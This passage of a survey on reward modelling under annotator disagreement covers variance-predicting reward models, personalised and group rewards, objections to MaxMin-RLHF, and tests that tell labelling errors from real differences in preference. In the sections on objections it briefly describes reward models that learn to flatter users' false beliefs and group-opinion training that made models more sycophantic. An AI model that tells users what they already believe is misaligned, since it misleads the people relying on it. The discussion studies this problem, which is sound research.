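| Second minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

All three groups gained, including the majority. However, the single reward model was less accurate than random guessing, so some of the improvement may reflect a poor baseline. It is also unclear why one group counts as the majority when all three had 20 members. The dataset had only 971 labels, and the researchers did not train a policy.

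### Predicting the spread of preferences

A reward model can represent disagreement without sorting people into groups. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each answer a mean score μ and a variance σ², treating each annotator's score as a random draw. If the draws for answers A and B are independent, A's score minus B's has mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)². Training requires several labels per pair, but no record of who gave them.

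Knowing how strongly people prefer an answer also helps. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference below 0.5 as a tie and one above 1.5 as a significant preference. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% will call a tie, and 45% will significantly prefer one answer. If annotators could only choose A or B, both cases would look like an even split.

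The next table compares this model with a standard one trained on all the individual labels. "Detection" is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
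| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Modelling the variance did not reduce accuracy, but detection was still far from reliable. A developer could use the model to find prompts where the assistant should ask what the user wants. But the model doesn't identify which users prefer which answer, and training the policy on its average score would bring back the original problem. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) takes this averaging approach, predicting a distribution of preferences and then optimising the expected reward.

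Testing with an AI judge can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed, about as often as on pairs where people agreed.

Most datasets have only one label per pair of responses, so in *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) estimated disagreement by asking a language model to vote ten times on each pair. They trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the votes were more one-sided. The correlation between its predictions and people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. The test had only 150 pairs, and repeated votes from one language model may be a poor measure of how real people differ.

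### A reward for each user

Personalised reward models are meant to capture what each user wants. Few users give enough feedback to train a whole model, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a small set of shared reward components and estimate only how much each user cares about each one. A handful of labels can then produce a personal reward, but the estimate may be poor.

In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared personal, group and pooled rewards in simulations with four types of robot. Each of 30 scripted users labelled 50 or 100 short movements as good or bad. Their method, PREC, sorted the users into two, three or five groups and trained a policy for each group. It used the same alternating procedure as MaxMin-RLHF, but each reward model also learned a little from users outside its group, to keep the models for small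 groups from overfitting.

With three or five groups, PREC produced higher satisfaction than either a pooled reward or personal rewards, both on average and among the worst-off 30% of users. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Grouping therefore seems a good compromise when feedback is scarce and noisy, though personal rewards might do better with more labels per user.

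### Objections to separate rewards

Developers can easily choose the wrong groups, especially if they define them by demographics. *GRASP*, a 2023 paper, measures how distinct a group is by dividing agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means that members agree with one another as much as with outsiders. When *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) applied this measure to safety ratings, the values for single age, ethnic and gender groups ranged only from 0.97 to 1.12. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that individual differences may explain much of the variation in labels.

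Averaging within a group can also hide minority preferences. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds its training data by keeping a group's most popular answer to a survey question and rejecting every other answer, including those that a large minority chose. Inferring groups from the labels avoids crude demographic categories, and sharing information between groups limits the damage from a wrong assignment. But developers still have to choose how many groups to use, and having more groups leaves fewer labels for each.

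Another objection is that protecting the worst-off group gives small or hostile groups too much influence. MaxMin-RLHF ignores group size, so 1% of annotators can count as much as the other 99%. Suppose the large group scores answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the small group scores A at 0 and B at 3. If the policy gives A with probability p and there is no KL penalty, the groups' average rewards are p and 3(1 − p). MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the lower of the two, which gives p = 0.75, so the small group gets its preferred answer a quarter of the time.

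The result also depends on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 3 from both of the small group's scores doesn't change the choices those scores predict, but it lowers the group's average reward to −3p, and the policy then never gives A. Mukherjee and colleagues note that their linear reward model restricts the scores enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. This restriction doesn't show that the group with the lowest score is the least satisfied.

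One reply is to limit which preferences count. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a 2026 position paper, argues for an objective floor that takes priority over preferences, and accepts that this would rule out many things people want. Such a floor could exclude a group that wants dangerous advice, but it would not settle how much influence a harmless minority should have. A developer can instead choose a point between averaging and MaxMin. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does this when deciding whose feedback to collect, using explicit weights for each group and a separate setting for how much to favour groups the model serves badly. Choosing these values is still a value judgement, but other people can see and dispute it.

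*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, a 2026 paper on country-specific reward models, gives less weight to minority labels that differ sharply from a global reward model, so that the resulting model does not become too biased. This may also suppress the preferences that make a country distinctive.

Personal rewards can also entrench a user's mistakes. Someone who believes that reheating makes any rice safe will probably prefer answers that agree, and a personal reward model would learn to reward them. Group rewards may have a similar effect, since *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* found that training a model to match a group's opinions made it more sycophantic on some measures and less on others.

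The natural reply is to personalise style and keep a shared standard for facts. Length, one aspect of style, played a part in 38% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those they sampled from HelpSteer2. But a single preference label combines judgements of style and factual accuracy, and none of the experiments above reports whether separate rewards made answers less accurate.

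### Telling an error from a difference

A developer who wants to correct labeling errors but keep real differences in preference has to tell them apart. The table shows four tests that can help and the result each would usually give.

| Test | Random slip | Shared false belief | Difference in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the facts | Exposes it | Exposes it | Finds no error |
| Repeat the question | Answer often changes | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
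| Ask for reasons and review them later | Annotator often withdraws the label | Annotator usually keeps the label | Annotator keeps the label |
| Compare agreement within and between groups | Low agreement everywhere | High agreement among believers | High agreement among people with the same taste |

Only a factual check can distinguish a shared false belief from a matter of taste, so it should come first when a claim can be checked. It also has the best evidence in reward modelling, since the Skywork team's reward models improved much more when annotators could look things up.

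Asking people the same question twice shows how much disagreement comes from their own inconsistency. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated some of the same images again after five months. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.79, significantly higher than the correlation between different people. This suggests that some of the disagreement between people reflected stable differences and some came from inconsistency. For preference labels, the evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms. They add that people often answer without having a real opinion, in which case there is no error to correct or preference to preserve.

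*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on stated reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons without seeing who had written them, and rejected 11% of their own. The researchers counted 129 of the 878 distinct labels as errors because none of the annotators who had given them still supported them. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after these reviews, but the average pair still had 1.5 acceptable labels, so the data contained real differences as well as errors.

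These were not preference labels, and Wu's choice-blindness experiment shows that people can readily justify a choice they didn't make. The delay may help, because annotators have to judge whether a reason makes sense instead of defending a recent choice. The two rounds also took about 41 hours per annotator, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item, so a developer could realistically use the procedure only on a sample.

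Annotators' reasons can also reveal differences that their labels don't show. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of cases.

Agreement within groups is useful mainly for separating real differences of opinion from carelessness. *NUTMEG*, a 2025 paper, estimates each annotator's competence and each group's preferred label together, so that a group's consistent disagreement doesn't count as incompetence. In its experiments, the method recovered the groups' separate labels and reduced the influence of spam. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader statistical model that separates the effects of difficult items, annotators' lasting tendencies and momentary lapses. It also includes a test of whether a task behaves as though it has one correct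 answer for everyone or different answers for different people. The paper tries this approach on the VariErr data. A similar study of preference labels would need several annotators per pair and some repeated questions.
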